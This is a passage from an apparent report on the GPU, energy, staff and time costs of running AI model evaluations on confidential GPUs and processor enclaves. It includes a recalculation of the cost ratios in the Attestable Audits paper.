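The Blackwell studies didn't time attestation or the start of the confidential virtual machine. If the two together took an hour, eight idle B200s would cost $68. Software that checks and protects each request can also add a recurring delay. *OpenPcc* (2026) tested an open-source framework of this kind with Llama 3 8B on an H100. It separates the framework's delay from the hardware's and reports that the framework adds a single-digit percentage of the GPU's computing time to each request. The serving benchmarks don't include this delay, so an evaluator who uses such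 a framework should add it to L.

Adapting the software takes staff time. Raising the server from 70% to 94.6% of its normal throughput would save 137 GPU-hours, or $1,160, per billion tokens. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, the work pays for itself in one billion-token run if it takes less than about twelve hours. A longer project makes sense only if the evaluator will reuse the software or someone else has already done most of the work, as NVIDIA's engineers have for SGLang. Inspecting the model's internals requires more new software, such as the export controls that Tinfoil describes in Pour Demain's design.

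Diagnosing a slow run is also harder without GPU profilers. Asad and Grunseid suggest profiling the processor inside the virtual machine, marking stages of the serving program and watching total throughput. If these methods don't find the cause, engineers have to reproduce the problem in developer mode. A day of this on eight B200s costs $1,630, nine times the extra cost of the MiniMax run.

Confidential mode adds little to the cost of electricity. Going by Asad and Grunseid's figures for Qwen3-8B on unadapted SGLang with 64 requests, it raises energy per token by 29%, which adds about 5 kilowatt-hours, or around a dollar, per billion tokens. They conclude that confidential mode doesn't raise energy use, because a waiting GPU draws less power, but in this case the longer run more than offsets that saving.

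### Compared with the rest of the budget

Large agent evaluations cost much more than the extra $180. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that 21,730 agent runs, across nine models and nine benchmarks, cost about $40,000. Model providers charge by the token, so that sum is not a GPU bill. If it were, MiniMax's 5.4% overhead would add about $2,300, and Kimi's 32% loss on unadapted vLLM would add about $18,800.

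Staff costs are likely to exceed the extra GPU cost in any evaluation where two organisations have to agree on code and contracts. At $100 an hour, $180 pays for less than two hours of one person's work, and a two-hour meeting of five people would cost $1,000. This supports the Gemini pilot organisers' view that people's time is now the main obstacle, at least when the software has been adapted and the model fits on one server.

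### Why processor-only enclaves cost so much more

*Attestable Audits* states that its enclaves cost 2.2 times as much as ordinary processor inference and 21.7 times as much as GPU inference. The second number is wrong for an enclave. The paper's own table gives these prices:

| Machine | Price per hour | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores | $0.38 | 1.84 | $5.80 |
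| Ordinary processor, 4 cores | $0.19 | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Ordinary processor, 8 cores | $0.38 | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| Ordinary L40S GPU | $0.89 | 202 | $0.12 |

The figure of 21.7 is the ratio of the ordinary four-core processor's cost to the GPU's ($2.61 ÷ $0.12). The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Generating a billion tokens on a single enclave would take 17 years and cost $58,000.

Neither ratio applies to a confidential GPU, because the enclaves had no GPU at all. Nearly all of the difference comes from running the model on a few processor cores, while NVIDIA's confidential mode does not slow the GPU's arithmetic. The 2.2 also includes a doubling in price, because the researchers had to rent eight cores to give an Amazon Nitro Enclave four. With four cores in both cases, throughput was only 10% lower in the enclave.

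The comparison with the GPU is also uneven because the processors ran Llama 3.1 8B compressed to 4 bits, while the GPU ran it at 16 bits. The model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, in the enclave and 58.9% on the GPU. Compression probably explains much of this gap, since the compressed model also scored only 48.6 to 52.6% outside the enclave. The paper suggests that a version with confidential GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times, but it didn't test one. In the later GPU benchmarks, multipliers ranged from about 1.0 to 2.4 for models that stayed in GPU memory, even with speculative decoding.

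Processor enclaves can still be cheaper than GPUs for small jobs. *Confidential LLM Inference* compared the cost of running Llama 2 7B on a confidential H100 and on TDX-protected Intel processors with special circuits for matrix arithmetic, using Google's discounted spot prices for the processors. At the smallest batches, the GPU cost up to twice as much per token because it sat mostly idle. At a batch size of 128, the costs were equal. Evaluators can usually fill large batches, and with a 70-billion-parameter model even two processors took longer than the study's target of 200 milliseconds per token, so processor enclaves can't replace GPUs for models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

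### When the overhead would change what gets run

An overhead below about 15% should rarely prevent an evaluation. It raises the cost by less than Nebius's October price rise did, so an evaluator who could afford the run in October could probably still afford it. At 30%, a fixed GPU budget pays for about two runs instead of three. The evaluator might then drop repeated runs, which are needed to estimate random variation, or the agent tests that use the most tokens. Above 50%, the same budget covers less than half of the original programme, and the evaluator would probably have to drop whole categories of tests.

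These thresholds are judgements, and they assume that GPU time is the evaluator's main constraint. For a single billion-token run, even the 46% case adds about $3,700, which a government institute or a large developer could easily pay. The $49,000 minimum rental would be more likely to deter a small nonprofit.

Time can be a tighter limit than money. If a developer gives an evaluator one week with a model before its release, the eight B200s could run the billion-token test three times in that week, whether confidential mode was off or was on with adapted software. They could run it twice if the server kept 70% of its throughput, and only once at 46%.
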